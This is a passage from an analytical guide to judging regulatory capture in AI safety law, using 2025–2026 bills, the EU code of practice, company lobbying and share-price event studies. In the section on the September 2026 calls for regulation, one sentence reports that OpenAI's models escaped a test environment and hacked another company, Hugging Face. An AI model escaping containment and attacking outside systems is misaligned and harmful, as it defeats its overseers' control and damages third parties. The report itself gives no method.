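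A second method, called local alignment, looks for the best-matching stretch in two long documents. It adds points for each matching word and subtracts them for each changed, added or missing one. With two points for a match and a one-point penalty for a change, the sentences above score 18 up to "within". Including the rest would lower the score to 16, so the match is the first nine words. Burgess and colleagues (2016) used this method in *The Legislative Influence Detector*, after a search engine had picked out likely pairs. They found 14,137 cases of American state bills sharing text with model legislation, and 45,405 of bills sharing text with other bills.

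The larger number is a reason to interpret matches cautiously, because legislators constantly copy from each other. Two bills may also share a passage because both took it from an older law. The leaked Anthropic draft and the FRONTIER Act set the same minimum size for a catastrophe, but SB 53 had the same figures first. Anthropic's Anthony Cimino said in the statement that Mowshowitz quotes that the draft's threshold came directly from California law. Software would flag the resemblance between the draft and the Act, but that match doesn't establish that one copied the other.

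A law can also resemble a company's policy because the company's practice came first. Anthropic wrote that SB 53 formalised transparency practices that responsible labs already followed voluntarily. Shared wording can arise this way without anyone slipping text into the bill. But turning a company's existing practices into law can also raise its rivals' costs, as a former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues. The analyst still has to ask whether those practices reduce the hazard.

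A company may still have asked for wording that matches an earlier law. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* describes letters in which OpenAI executives urged Massachusetts lawmakers to consider a requirement similar to one in an Illinois bill. If Massachusetts adopted the suggestion, text-matching software would trace the wording to Illinois, and only the letters would show that OpenAI had asked for it.

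Software also misses requests that drafters reword. If a company asks that "no model be suspended without prior judicial approval" and a drafter writes that "the court shall first determine" whether a risk exists, a search for shared five-word runs will not find a match. It helps to remove any text that matches an earlier statute, run the comparison on what remains, and then read the letters for ideas as well as phrases.

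### Copied bills and public comments

The largest count of copied bills comes from "Copy, Paste, Legislate", a 2019 investigation by USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity. Reporters used software to compare model legislation with nearly a million bills from Congress and all 50 states. They found at least 10,000 bills, introduced over eight years, that copied model legislation almost entirely, and more than 2,100 of them became law.

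About one in five copied bills therefore passed, but that doesn't show that copying helps a bill pass. To test that, we would need the pass rate of similar bills that weren't copied. The model texts came from liberal and conservative groups as well as from industry. Advocacy groups also propose legislation in AI policy. Encode, whose general counsel criticised the leaked draft, sponsored SB 53, so an analyst tracing that law should check the group's letters as carefully as a company's.

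In *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (2014), Alexander Hertel-Fernandez matched state bills to texts from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group that brings conservative state legislators together with businesses, to study which legislators copy them. Legislators relied on ALEC's texts more when they had little staff, time or experience. A legislator without an expert on staff may copy a bill as much because they need help drafting it as because they agree with it. Few state legislatures employ anyone who has tested a frontier model, so legislators seem especially likely to use ready-made text for AI bills.

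A federal agency that writes a rule normally has to publish a proposal, invite public comments and consider them. One worry is *information capture*, in which companies gain control over a rule by sending officials so much technical material that no one else can match or check it.

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 40 federal requests for comment on AI. They started with 13,698 comments and kept 2,664 after removing short submissions, mass mailings and files they couldn't read. They used a language model to extract every source the comments cited, and checked the output against comments they had marked by hand.

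Businesses cited less than any other kind of organisation. Comments from universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations cited more laws and government documents than individual companies did, which may mean that companies leave the legal argument to their associations.

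These results are evidence against one simple account of capture, in which companies overwhelm officials with citations, but they don't show that companies lack influence. A company can describe its own unpublished tests without citing anything, and an official may value that more than a list of articles. The study also measured what commenters supplied, not whether any agency changed its text in response. Tran and colleagues point out that companies can also influence officials in other ways, including lobbying and congressional testimony.

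They also checked how often commenters cited their own organisation's work. Just 38 of 779 commenters accounted for 55% of these self-citations, and the 38 included civil society groups, companies, universities and trade associations. Self-citations made up 40% of the research that universities cited and 16% of the research that businesses cited, which contradicts a statement in the paper's discussion that businesses most often refer to their own research. More notably, 64% of the businesses' own research was in preprints, which outside reviewers had not yet approved.

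Studies disagree about whether comments change rules. Early work found little sign that businesses had disproportionate influence. Later research by Susan Webb Yackee and others found that agencies do respond to comments and that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have more effect on final rules. But a study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 found that about two thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments from well-resourced groups only to reject them, perhaps to protect the rule in court. So an analyst who finds a company cited in the official explanation of a rule should check whether the binding text changed.

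### Carpenter's standard of proof

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter thinks scholars allege capture too easily. In his chapter of *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, "Detecting and Measuring Capture", he argues that a full demonstration needs three things:

- a stated account of the public interest, specific enough that evidence could prove it wrong
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's
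- action by the industry, intended to produce the shift and effective enough that it plausibly did

If the minister raises the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, the first part requires the accuser to say what the threshold should do, such as cover every model that can help a novice grow a pathogen. The second requires evidence that some models between the two figures can do this. The third requires something like the April letter, and a reason to think the minister would otherwise have left the threshold alone. The accuser doesn't have to show malice, because a company that sincerely believes the lower threshold is foolish still intends to raise it.

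Carpenter holds that a match between a rule and a company's wishes doesn't establish capture. Companies and the public sometimes want the same thing, and the easiest mistake is to stop investigating once such a match is found.

The standard is hard to meet, and an industry that keeps its requests out of writing can make the third part impossible to prove. Capture may therefore have occurred even when an analyst can't prove it. The analyst can still report a smaller finding, such as that a company asked for a change and got it, without calling it capture.

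### How the leaked draft reached Congress

Politico made the draft public on 16 October 2026, relying on three people who knew about the company's efforts, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026).

Nobody could have established the draft's origin from the document alone. Rijo worked from a copy on LinkedIn and found that the word "Anthropic" appears nowhere in its 37 pages. The draft has no sponsor, bill number or cover letter. Each page carries a confidentiality notice, the label "Attorney Work Product" and a last-edited date of 29 September. Rijo hadn't seen Politico's report and, on that evidence, was right to treat the draft as unverified.

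In TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson says the bill "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework", which the company had promoted to federal and state lawmakers since June. Cimino said that federal policymakers wanted to know what the framework could look like as a bill, and that the company shared its "translation" with a few congressional offices already working on the subject.

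Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, added on 7 December that some congressional offices had asked for the language and that he had not read the document himself, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. He said his staff had gone beyond their task by turning legislative concepts into a complete text, and that the company's position on regulation had not changed.

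Politico's sources and the company agree on who wrote the draft and who received it, but differ in emphasis on who started it. Both versions could be true, since a company can promote an idea for months before an office asks to see it in legal language. An email from one of those offices would help, but the Freedom of Information Act doesn't cover Congress, so the public will probably see one only if an office releases it.

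Amodei had not read the draft, which is evidence about his own intent but much weaker evidence about the company's, because companies usually lobby through their staff. Legislation had also been the aim for some time. In a June essay, Amodei described the framework as a "legislative proposal on frontier model testing".

Because the company names the framework as the source, an analyst can compare the two texts without guessing about motives. Anthropic (2026) describes the June version in enough detail for this comparison.

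| | Framework, June 2026 | Leaked draft, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Compute threshold** | 10^25 operations | 10^25 operations |
| **Outside evaluators** | Government should publish standards for them and explore licensing | They certify themselves, with no standards or licensing |
| **Ways to stop a model** | Several options, including a provisional order that lapses unless a court upholds it | A court order |
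| **Updating** | An agency reviews who is covered every year, and could have a broader rulemaking role | Commerce can't set standards for evaluators or for safe models |
| **State law** | Preempted only if the federal law is at least as strong as the framework | Preempted |

Some of these differences are consistent with the word "translation". The framework lists court enforcement as one option among several and allows lawmakers to begin with a lighter approach, so a drafter had to choose. The provisional order is close to the seven-day design, which would have combined speed with early review by a judge. The company had thought of that design in June and left it out in September.

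The treatment of evaluators is harder to explain as a translation. The framework warns about "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the evaluator that will ask the least of them. It suggests agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random. As Hashim describes it, the draft has no such protection. It would still displace state law, although Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says Congress shouldn't do that without a federal law at least as strong as the framework.

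These changes would benefit every covered developer but not entrants below the thresholds. The drafting history therefore points towards weakening, as the comparison with the FRONTIER Act did. It doesn't meet Carpenter's standard because policy hasn't shifted, although the company plainly acted. Cimino's defence of the draft suggests the omissions may also have been an opening offer.

Stanciuc reports that a rewrite of the preemption wording has been promised. If the new text also restores standards for evaluators, it becomes more plausible that staff left them out through careless drafting. If it narrows preemption but still lets evaluators certify themselves, the omission will look more deliberate.

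### New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and California enacted SB 53 a few months later. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December, after legislative leaders agreed to amend it the following year. New York governors often bargain this way, so the text that legislators first vote on may differ from the text that takes effect.

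| | RAISE as passed, June 2025 | SB 53, September 2025 | RAISE as amended, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who bears the main duties** | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers with yearly revenue over $500 million | As in California |
| **Deaths or serious injuries** | 100 or more | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| **Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk** | Forbidden | No ban | No ban |
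| **Deadline for reporting incidents** | 72 hours | Usually 15 days | 72 hours |
| **Highest fine** | $10 million, then $30 million for a repeat | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for a repeat |

The newsletter Transformer reported in December 2025 that Hochul's office had first proposed replacing the whole bill with language taken almost word for word from SB 53. The compromise kept New York's shorter reporting deadline and added an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

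Text-matching software would correctly identify California as the source of most of the amended act. Hochul said publicly that using California's text would give two leading technology states a common standard, and companies do save money when two states use the same definitions. But uniformity doesn't explain why New York dropped its ban on releasing dangerous models. It could have adopted California's definitions and kept the ban, just as it kept the 72-hour deadline.

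Technology trade groups had opposed the bill, and the lower fines and the removal of the ban favour the companies it covers. The lower casualty figure works against those companies because it brings smaller disasters under the law. The change from spending to revenue helps entrants like the new lab with rich investors and little revenue. The June text would probably have imposed the main duties on that lab, but the amended text does not.

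To learn why the ban disappeared, an analyst could start with the *bill jacket*, the file of letters and agency advice that a New York governor's office keeps on each bill it receives. State lobbying reports also list the bills that each client tried to influence. A company letter asking the governor to substitute SB 53, sent before the governor's office made its proposal, would be strong evidence of action and intent. Without such a letter, the record shows that companies had reason to want the change and that the governor had a plausible reason of her own to propose it.

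New York's law also reflects compromises made in California. AiNews reports that an expert panel convened by Newsom helped shape SB 53, and that in September 2025, shortly before the bill passed, lawmakers removed a provision that would have required outside audits. One of the panel's leaders, the Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li, had co-founded the AI company World Labs. The analyst should record that connection, but it is evidence only that the company had a way to influence the bill, not that it asked for any change. When one state copies another's law, anyone tracing a missing clause has to search the first state's drafts as well.

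### Company access to the EU's rules

The European Commission's first proposal for the AI Act, in April 2021, had no separate duties for general-purpose models. When legislators began adding them, companies tried to shape them. In September 2022 OpenAI sent European officials a paper arguing that general-purpose systems should not count as high-risk by default. Time magazine obtained the paper through a freedom-of-information request and reported in June 2023 that several of the company's suggestions matched changes in the text that the European Parliament had just approved.

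Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023, 84 of them with industry. The count shows very unequal access, but it doesn't show what anyone asked for. Companies may also have requested more meetings because the law would bind them and not campaigners.

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct in place of binding duties for the most general models. Mistral, a French start-up with a former official among its backers, wanted something close to this. The negotiators still kept binding duties in the final law, with heavier ones for models presumed to pose a "systemic risk", including those trained with more than 10^25 operations.

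Whether policy moved towards the industry depends on the baseline. The final act put more duties on model developers than the 2021 proposal did, but fewer than they would have faced if every general-purpose system had counted as high-risk. Carpenter's first requirement is useful here because the accuser has to choose a version of the public interest before choosing a baseline. The evidence on the third requirement is unusually good because Time published the company's own paper.

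The act left much of the detail to a code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply. The legislators gave companies a larger role in drafting the code than civil society groups and academics. Article 56 lets the Commission's AI Office invite model developers to take part in drawing it up, while the other groups "may support the process".

Independent experts led the drafting, with nearly 1,000 participants, and published three drafts before the final text of July 2025. Developers also met those experts in separate workshops. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl complained that other participants had much less chance to speak and often could only type questions and vote on them.

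The second step of the procedure is easy because the drafts were published. The first draft, in November 2024, named six systemic risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. The final code requires developers to assess four of these, leaving out automated research and discrimination, although they must also look for other systemic risks.

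A shorter list means less work for every developer, and civil society groups objected to the reduced place of discrimination. In the drafters' defence, the act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, while much weaker systems can discriminate. That argument is less convincing for automated research, where the most capable models matter most. The code also kept a general duty to bring in outside evaluators, with exceptions, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that companies simply wrote it.

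### When an interested party writes a good rule

AI companies know things that legislators don't, such as how thieves have tried to copy their models, how long a serious safety test takes, and which safeguards their own staff can get around. A legislator who refuses all text from companies will have to guess at these things and may write a rule that is expensive and easy to evade.

Anthropic's two texts are a good test of how much authorship can predict, because the same company wrote both but they differ in how well they fit the hazard. The June framework includes remedies for evaluator shopping that a legislator would want from an insider, and the September draft omits them. Someone who judged the texts only by whether they trusted Anthropic would have accepted both or rejected both.

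Knowing who drafted each provision still helps an analyst decide where to look first. Suppose a bill has 100 provisions, and companies drafted 20 of them. Eight of those 20 are stricter or more lenient than the hazard requires, and so are eight of the other 80. An analyst who starts with the companies' provisions will find half of the flawed provisions after reading a fifth of the bill. But a legislator who struck out everything the companies wrote would also lose 12 sound provisions.

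As a precaution, the analyst can have someone rate how well each provision fits the hazard before learning who wrote it, then reveal the author and ask for a second rating. A lower second rating may be justified, because knowing that a company's lawyers chose a phrase is a good reason to search it for a loophole, but the rater should be able to point to the loophole.

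## Reading companies' support, opposition and share prices

Companies also take public positions on rules, including rules they did not help write. On 2 December 2026, Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* quoted two Axios columnists who saw the leading developers' requests for limits as an admission that they don't trust themselves or each other. The site added that the companies may just want to block new competitors. The requests are consistent with both explanations, so an analyst needs other evidence to distinguish between them.

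### Four reasons to support a rule

A company may support a rule because the rule hurts rivals, because the company already complies, because it fears something stricter, or because its leaders believe the hazard is real. A company can have several of these motives at once, and any of them can lead to the same press release. But companies with different motives should react differently when the rule changes.

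| Main motive | What the company would probably do |
|---|---|
| The rule hurts rivals | Oppose a change that lowers rivals' costs, even if its own costs and the safety benefit stay the same |
| It already complies | Support duties that match its present practice and oppose new ones, even if the new ones would cost rivals just as much |
| It fears a stricter rule | Start supporting the milder rule when the stricter one looks likely, and lose interest once the threat has passed |
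| It believes in the hazard | Support a version that reduces the hazard more, even if that version costs it more than its rivals |

Suppose a legislator proposes that the government pay for the annual audit at small firms. A large developer would pay the same as before, and every firm would still be audited. If the developer fought the change, it would most likely be because it wanted its rivals to bear the cost. We could infer much less from its opposition to a fee proportional to revenue, because it might simply object to paying more.

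Rivals' reactions can also help show whether a rule favours one company. In 2009 Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, supported a law that gave the Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco. Its main competitors opposed the law, arguing that limits on advertising would lock in the leader's market share. Their opposition is some evidence that the law favoured Philip Morris, although any cigarette company had ordinary reasons to oppose it.

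A company may have motives besides belief for supporting a safety measure, even when that support costs it money. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that other companies grew more interested in the practice once candidates told them so. If he is right, the recruiting benefit of a voluntary safety measure can offset its cost, so a company that cared only about profit might adopt it.

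### California's two bills

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. OpenAI argued that Congress should regulate frontier safety. Lawmakers made several of the changes Anthropic had requested, and the company then told Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, but did not fully endorse it. Elon Musk supported the bill, though it would probably have covered his company, xAI. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter supporting it.

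If SB 1047 had mainly been an entry barrier, we would expect most incumbents to have welcomed it. Their opposition is evidence against that reading, but it isn't conclusive, because they may have hoped for a lighter federal law or no law at all. Many start-ups and their investors also opposed the bill, even though it would have directly regulated few start-ups. They feared that large developers would stop releasing the open models that start-ups use to build products.

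SB 53, the 2025 law, required less. Anthropic endorsed it three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI asked the governor to let companies meet the state's requirements by complying with federal or European arrangements, and several technology trade groups opposed the bill. After the signing, OpenAI and Meta spoke fairly warmly of the law.

Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 provides little evidence of its motives because, by the company's own account, the law formalised things it already did. Its requests on SB 1047 are slightly more informative. It wanted to remove a new agency and some lawsuits that would have burdened both it and its rivals, whereas a company trying to raise rivals' costs might have wanted to keep them.

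The requests are also consistent with a simple wish for less regulation. Amodei's June 2026 policy essay offers a third explanation, that laws written in 2023 and 2024 risked creating low-value paperwork while missing the main dangers. He writes that the risks are now clear enough for binding rules, and Anthropic's accompanying legislative proposal includes mandatory testing. A company that had only wanted to keep the transparency rules it already met would have had no reason to propose mandatory testing.

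### The capture charge

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture and blamed it for state laws that he said were damaging start-ups. Dario Amodei replied that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and that Anthropic had no reason to harm start-ups because they were among its most important customers.

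*David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026 and warned that an AI regulator would leave models waiting for approval while China moved ahead. (A DMV is a state office that licenses drivers and registers cars.) Amodei answered that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He pointed to exemptions based on revenue, training costs and capability.

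These exemptions are a good answer to the claim about small start-ups, but a weaker one for companies that release large open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Such a company could exceed the threshold, and it can't recall a model once people have copied it. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that the two companies were on the same side of the dispute over open models. An opinion piece, the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, argues that only rich companies could afford independent testing and that suppressing open models would hurt firms without billion-dollar training budgets.

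Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open-weight models while dealing with their specific risks. One test would be to offer Anthropic a rule that lets developers release any open model that passes the same danger tests as a closed one, with extra tests only for risks that arise because people can modify open models. If Anthropic opposed even that rule, Sacks's charge would be more plausible.

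Kahn mostly sides with Amodei and points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. Kahn accepts that larger chains probably find the rules easier to follow. The example shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but it is weaker evidence about AI because opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model.

Sacks and several of Anthropic's other critics are technology investors. Anyone who discounts Amodei's argument because of his financial interests should discount theirs for the same reason.

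### Political spending

The companies and their allies backed opposing groups before the November 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates), started in August 2025. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir. The group favours a single national framework over state AI laws, and said it had raised $125 million in 2025. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, who was running for Congress.

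Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safety regulation. Fortune reported that the group directly opposed super PACs backed by OpenAI's investors. Leading the Future's spending isn't direct evidence of OpenAI's position, because Brockman gave his money personally and other donors had their own interests.

Spending is better evidence than a statement because it costs money, but $20 million was not much for Anthropic. Kahn's figures imply that its revenue had reached an annual rate of about $9 billion at the end of 2025, so the gift was roughly a day's revenue. The gift shows that Anthropic wanted more regulation than Leading the Future did. A company would want that if it believed in the hazard, but also if it expected regulation to hurt its competitors.

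Spending against the sponsor of a safety law is ambiguous in the same way. Donors may have thought the law would damage a useful industry, or they may have wanted to protect their investments. Whatever their reason, if they weakened a rule needed to address the hazard, the result could be capture by weakening.

### The calls for regulation in September 2026

OpenAI's position on regulation has changed several times. In 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a federal agency to license AI models. By May 2025 he was asking for regulation that "does not slow us down", as Fortune (2025) noted in comparing his two appearances before Congress. In June 2026 he urged lawmakers not to require approval before a model's release and to fund government testing instead, according to *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026).

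Three months later, OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules, including independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations that models must pass before deployment, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. Requiring models to pass evaluations sounds close to the approvals Altman had opposed, though much depends on who decides whether a model has passed. CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* that OpenAI also endorsed the FRONTIER Act's outside reviews.

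Between June and September, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Semafor reported that Altman called this the first security incident he had "felt very viscerally" and said the company had stopped training the model involved. His response is consistent with a real change of belief. But the government also improvised restrictions on Anthropic's models and on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that summer, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), and OpenAI may have preferred a predictable law to more improvised restrictions. If OpenAI still supports the gates after that pressure eases, a change of belief will become the better explanation.

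A few days after OpenAI called for a slowdown, Amodei published his own call, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for its rivals, and Amodei says in his November essay that they have started work. This is the strongest public evidence of belief, because Anthropic accepted a burden that its rivals could refuse.

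The second step is harder to interpret. Amodei writes that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Karpf points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Karpf adds in a companion post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that Amodei wasn't concerned enough to delay the sale.

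Whether a slowdown would protect the leader depends on its design. Suppose, on an invented scale, that the leader's models score 100 for capability and a rival's score 80. If a rule limits every company to 10 points of progress a year, the rival will still be 20 points behind every year. If the rule stops everyone at 110 until safety methods improve, the rival can catch up while the leader waits. Anthropic's support for the second rule would be much better evidence that it believes in the hazard than its support for the first.

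Altman and Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's plan, so they evidently didn't think it was aimed at their own companies. But all three share an interest in keeping out newcomers. Joe Lonsdale raised this concern at a Reuters event in Austin that month, calling what OpenAI and Anthropic were promoting "very dangerous" and saying he didn't want an oligopoly controlling policy, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?*. He was objecting to people close to the companies funding outside groups that campaign for stricter rules.

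Lonsdale invests in Anthropic, so he might profit if the rules protected it. That makes his objection more credible than the same objection from an ordinary competitor. But his firm also invests in other technology companies, and he had backed Leading the Future, which uses outside money to campaign for the opposite policy.

In *AI is hardly the first industry where the big guys demanded regulation*, the columnist Timothy Carney (2026) rejected the assumption that big business always wants to be left alone. He is right about the history, as the Philip Morris case shows. A week later, in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, he argued that an industry doesn't need to capture rules when it is their "father" (Carney, 2026). That distinction matters less under Wei and colleagues' definition of capture, which covers industry influence at any stage. Industry authorship also doesn't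 settle whether the rules would reduce the hazard, since a company can write both good and bad provisions, as Anthropic's own two texts illustrate.

Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a July statement asking the government to help build the means to slow AI development if necessary. Meta's chief scientist signed, while Semafor reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, disagreed with the petition. This suggests that at least some employees' views don't simply follow their employer's policy. But many of them probably own shares in their companies, so they aren't disinterested either.

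Readers can also check a company's stated position against what it does elsewhere. Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reported that Anthropic and Google DeepMind argued in Europe for industry-led standards alongside government oversight. These facts suggest that Anthropic wants a say in who tests its models and how. They don't prove that the September call was insincere, because a company may reasonably prefer one testing body to another.

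### What share prices can add

Investors who buy and sell a company's shares have money at stake in judging what a rule will do to its profits. An *event study* uses their judgement by measuring how far a share price moves when news of a rule comes out, beyond what the market's own movement would explain:

**Abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)**

Here β is how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and α is its usual return on a day when the market doesn't move. An analyst estimates both from earlier trading, often over 100 days or more. Suppose α is zero, β is 1.5, and the market rises 1% on the day a committee approves a bill. We would expect the share to rise 1.5%. If it rises 4.5%, the abnormal return is 3%.

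That could still be chance. If the share's abnormal return typically varies by 2.5 percentage points from day to day (its standard deviation), a move of 3 points is unremarkable. Averaging the returns of 25 companies would reduce the standard deviation to 0.5 points if their shares moved independently. But shares in the same industry tend to move together, and an analyst who ignored this would be far too confident in the result, because with a correlation of 0.3 between each pair the standard deviation would be about 1.4 points.

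Investors may also have expected the news. If they already thought a bill had an 80% chance of passing, its passage would move a company's share price by only a fifth of the bill's full effect.

### The cotton-dust dispute

Cotton dust in textile mills causes byssinosis, or brown lung, which can leave workers permanently short of breath. In June 1978 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) set strict limits on the dust. In *A Positive Theory of Environmental Quality Regulation* (1982), Michael Maloney and Robert McCormick studied textile companies' share prices and found that the regulated firms had gained.

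Salop and Scheffman's favoured firm gained because the market price rose by more than its own costs. A whole industry can gain in the same way if a rule raises the cost of producing an extra yard of cloth by much more than the average cost per yard, because mills then cut output and the price rises. Customers pay for both the cleaner air and the extra profit. Mills with unusually high compliance costs may still lose.

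In *The Economic Consequences of the OSHA Cotton Dust Standards* (1986), John Hughes, Wesley Magat and William Ricks re-examined the share prices and disputed the finding that the standard had enriched the industry.

The history of the rule shows why two careful studies could disagree. OSHA proposed the standard in December 1976 and issued it 18 months later, and the textile industry fought it in court until the Supreme Court upheld most of it in June 1981. Investors could have learned something at each stage, so a study's result depends partly on which dates the researcher picks. The final rule was also milder than the proposal in its treatment of weaving and some other processes, so a rise in share prices when it came out might have reflected relief that the rule wasn't worse, even if the industry would have been richer with no rule at all.

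The lawsuit is evidence against Maloney and McCormick's finding, because an industry that expected to gain would have had little reason to sue. The finding could still be right if the trade association was acting for the mills that stood to lose, or if executives understood the effects less well than investors did. Showing whether the standard protected workers' lungs takes medical evidence rather than share prices.

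### What Anthropic's flotation makes possible

Anthropic began selling shares to the public on 19 November 2026, so a company whose business is almost entirely frontier AI now has a daily share price. If Congress unexpectedly advanced a strict safety bill, an analyst could directly measure how that price reacted. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have been listed for years, but most of their income comes from other businesses, which would hide a small effect on their share prices.

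By 4 December Anthropic's shares had traded on only 11 days, too few for a reliable estimate of β. A newly listed company's share price also tends to swing while investors work out what the company is worth, so a 2% change in Anthropic's value caused by a rule would be hard to detect.

Overlapping news will remain a problem even with years of data. Within about a week in September 2026, OpenAI asked for mandatory rules, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman said OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*). Bipartisan talks in a Senate committee were nearing a possible step forward (Gold and Wu, 2026, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*). If Anthropic had been publicly traded then, nobody could have said which of these events had moved its shares.

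An entry barrier would mainly harm start-ups, few of which have a public share price, so an event study might show that Anthropic gained without showing who lost. Anthropic's shares could also rise because investors expected the rule to work, preventing a disaster at a careless rival and the public backlash against all AI companies that would follow.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

A rule that protects the public can also be profitable for an incumbent. Karpf argues that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest cannot be aligned, but that is too strong for companies in general. Restrictions on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, are a well-known example. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, resisted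 restrictions for years.

In 1986 DuPont publicly backed international limits on CFCs, and in 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve production of the main ones. In March 1988, days after a scientific panel reported new evidence of ozone loss, DuPont said it would stop making them. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argue in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that the company also saw a commercial opportunity. CFCs had become a cheap commodity that many firms could make, while the substitutes needed expensive research, in which DuPont was a leader.

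DuPont may have had several motives for changing its position. The evidence had grown stronger, the United States might have imposed tougher rules on its own, and a worldwide ban would create a market for the substitutes. How much each motive mattered doesn't affect whether the ban fitted the hazard. Later agreements turned the cuts into a near-total phase-out, and CFC levels in the atmosphere have been falling. According to a 2022 United Nations scientific assessment, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

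The American government gave existing CFC producers free allowances based on how much they had made in 1986, which favoured incumbents more than the hazard required. As the limits on production tightened, CFCs grew scarce and their price rose, which would have given those producers a windfall. Congress taxed the chemicals from 1990, taking back part of the windfall while leaving the limits in place.

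## Combining the tests into a judgement

An analyst of an AI bill should judge each provision separately. In the American programme on CFCs, the limit on production worked, but the free allowances were a windfall for the companies that received them. A single verdict on the whole programme would have been wrong about one of the two.

### Two questions about each provision

The analyst asks whether a provision reduces the hazard, and whether it protects incumbents more than that reduction requires. The causal chain and the comparison with other designs help answer the first question. For the second, the analyst uses cost estimates to see how unequally the burden falls, and the same comparison to judge how much of that inequality is needed to reduce the hazard.

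Who wrote the provision and which companies support it are mainly evidence about why it exists, and they can't show that it works. They do give some evidence, though it is weak, about whether the provision protects incumbents, because a company usually knows its own costs better than outsiders do.

A provision can even make a hazard worse. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a regulator, the creator of a general-purpose AI system, and specialists who adapt it for particular uses. If the regulator sets a weak safety standard for the specialists alone, the product can end up less safe than with no standard, presumably because the creator does less safety work and expects the specialists to make up the difference. Suitable standards for both make the product safer and better. The result is theoretical, so we can't tell from it how often real rules backfire, but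 it gives some support to the worry one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees had about shifting duties from developers to deployers.

The answers lead to one of five verdicts:

| What the analyst finds | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The provision reduces the hazard by enough to justify its cost, and no available design does as well with less burden on entrants | Keep |
| It reduces the hazard but also covers firms or models that don't pose it | Narrow |
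| A different duty or way of checking would reduce the hazard at least as much and burden entrants less | Replace the mechanism |
| It covers the right firms, but the duty or its enforcement is too weak to do much | Strengthen |
| A missing fact could change the verdict, and someone could find it out before the decision | Gather more evidence |

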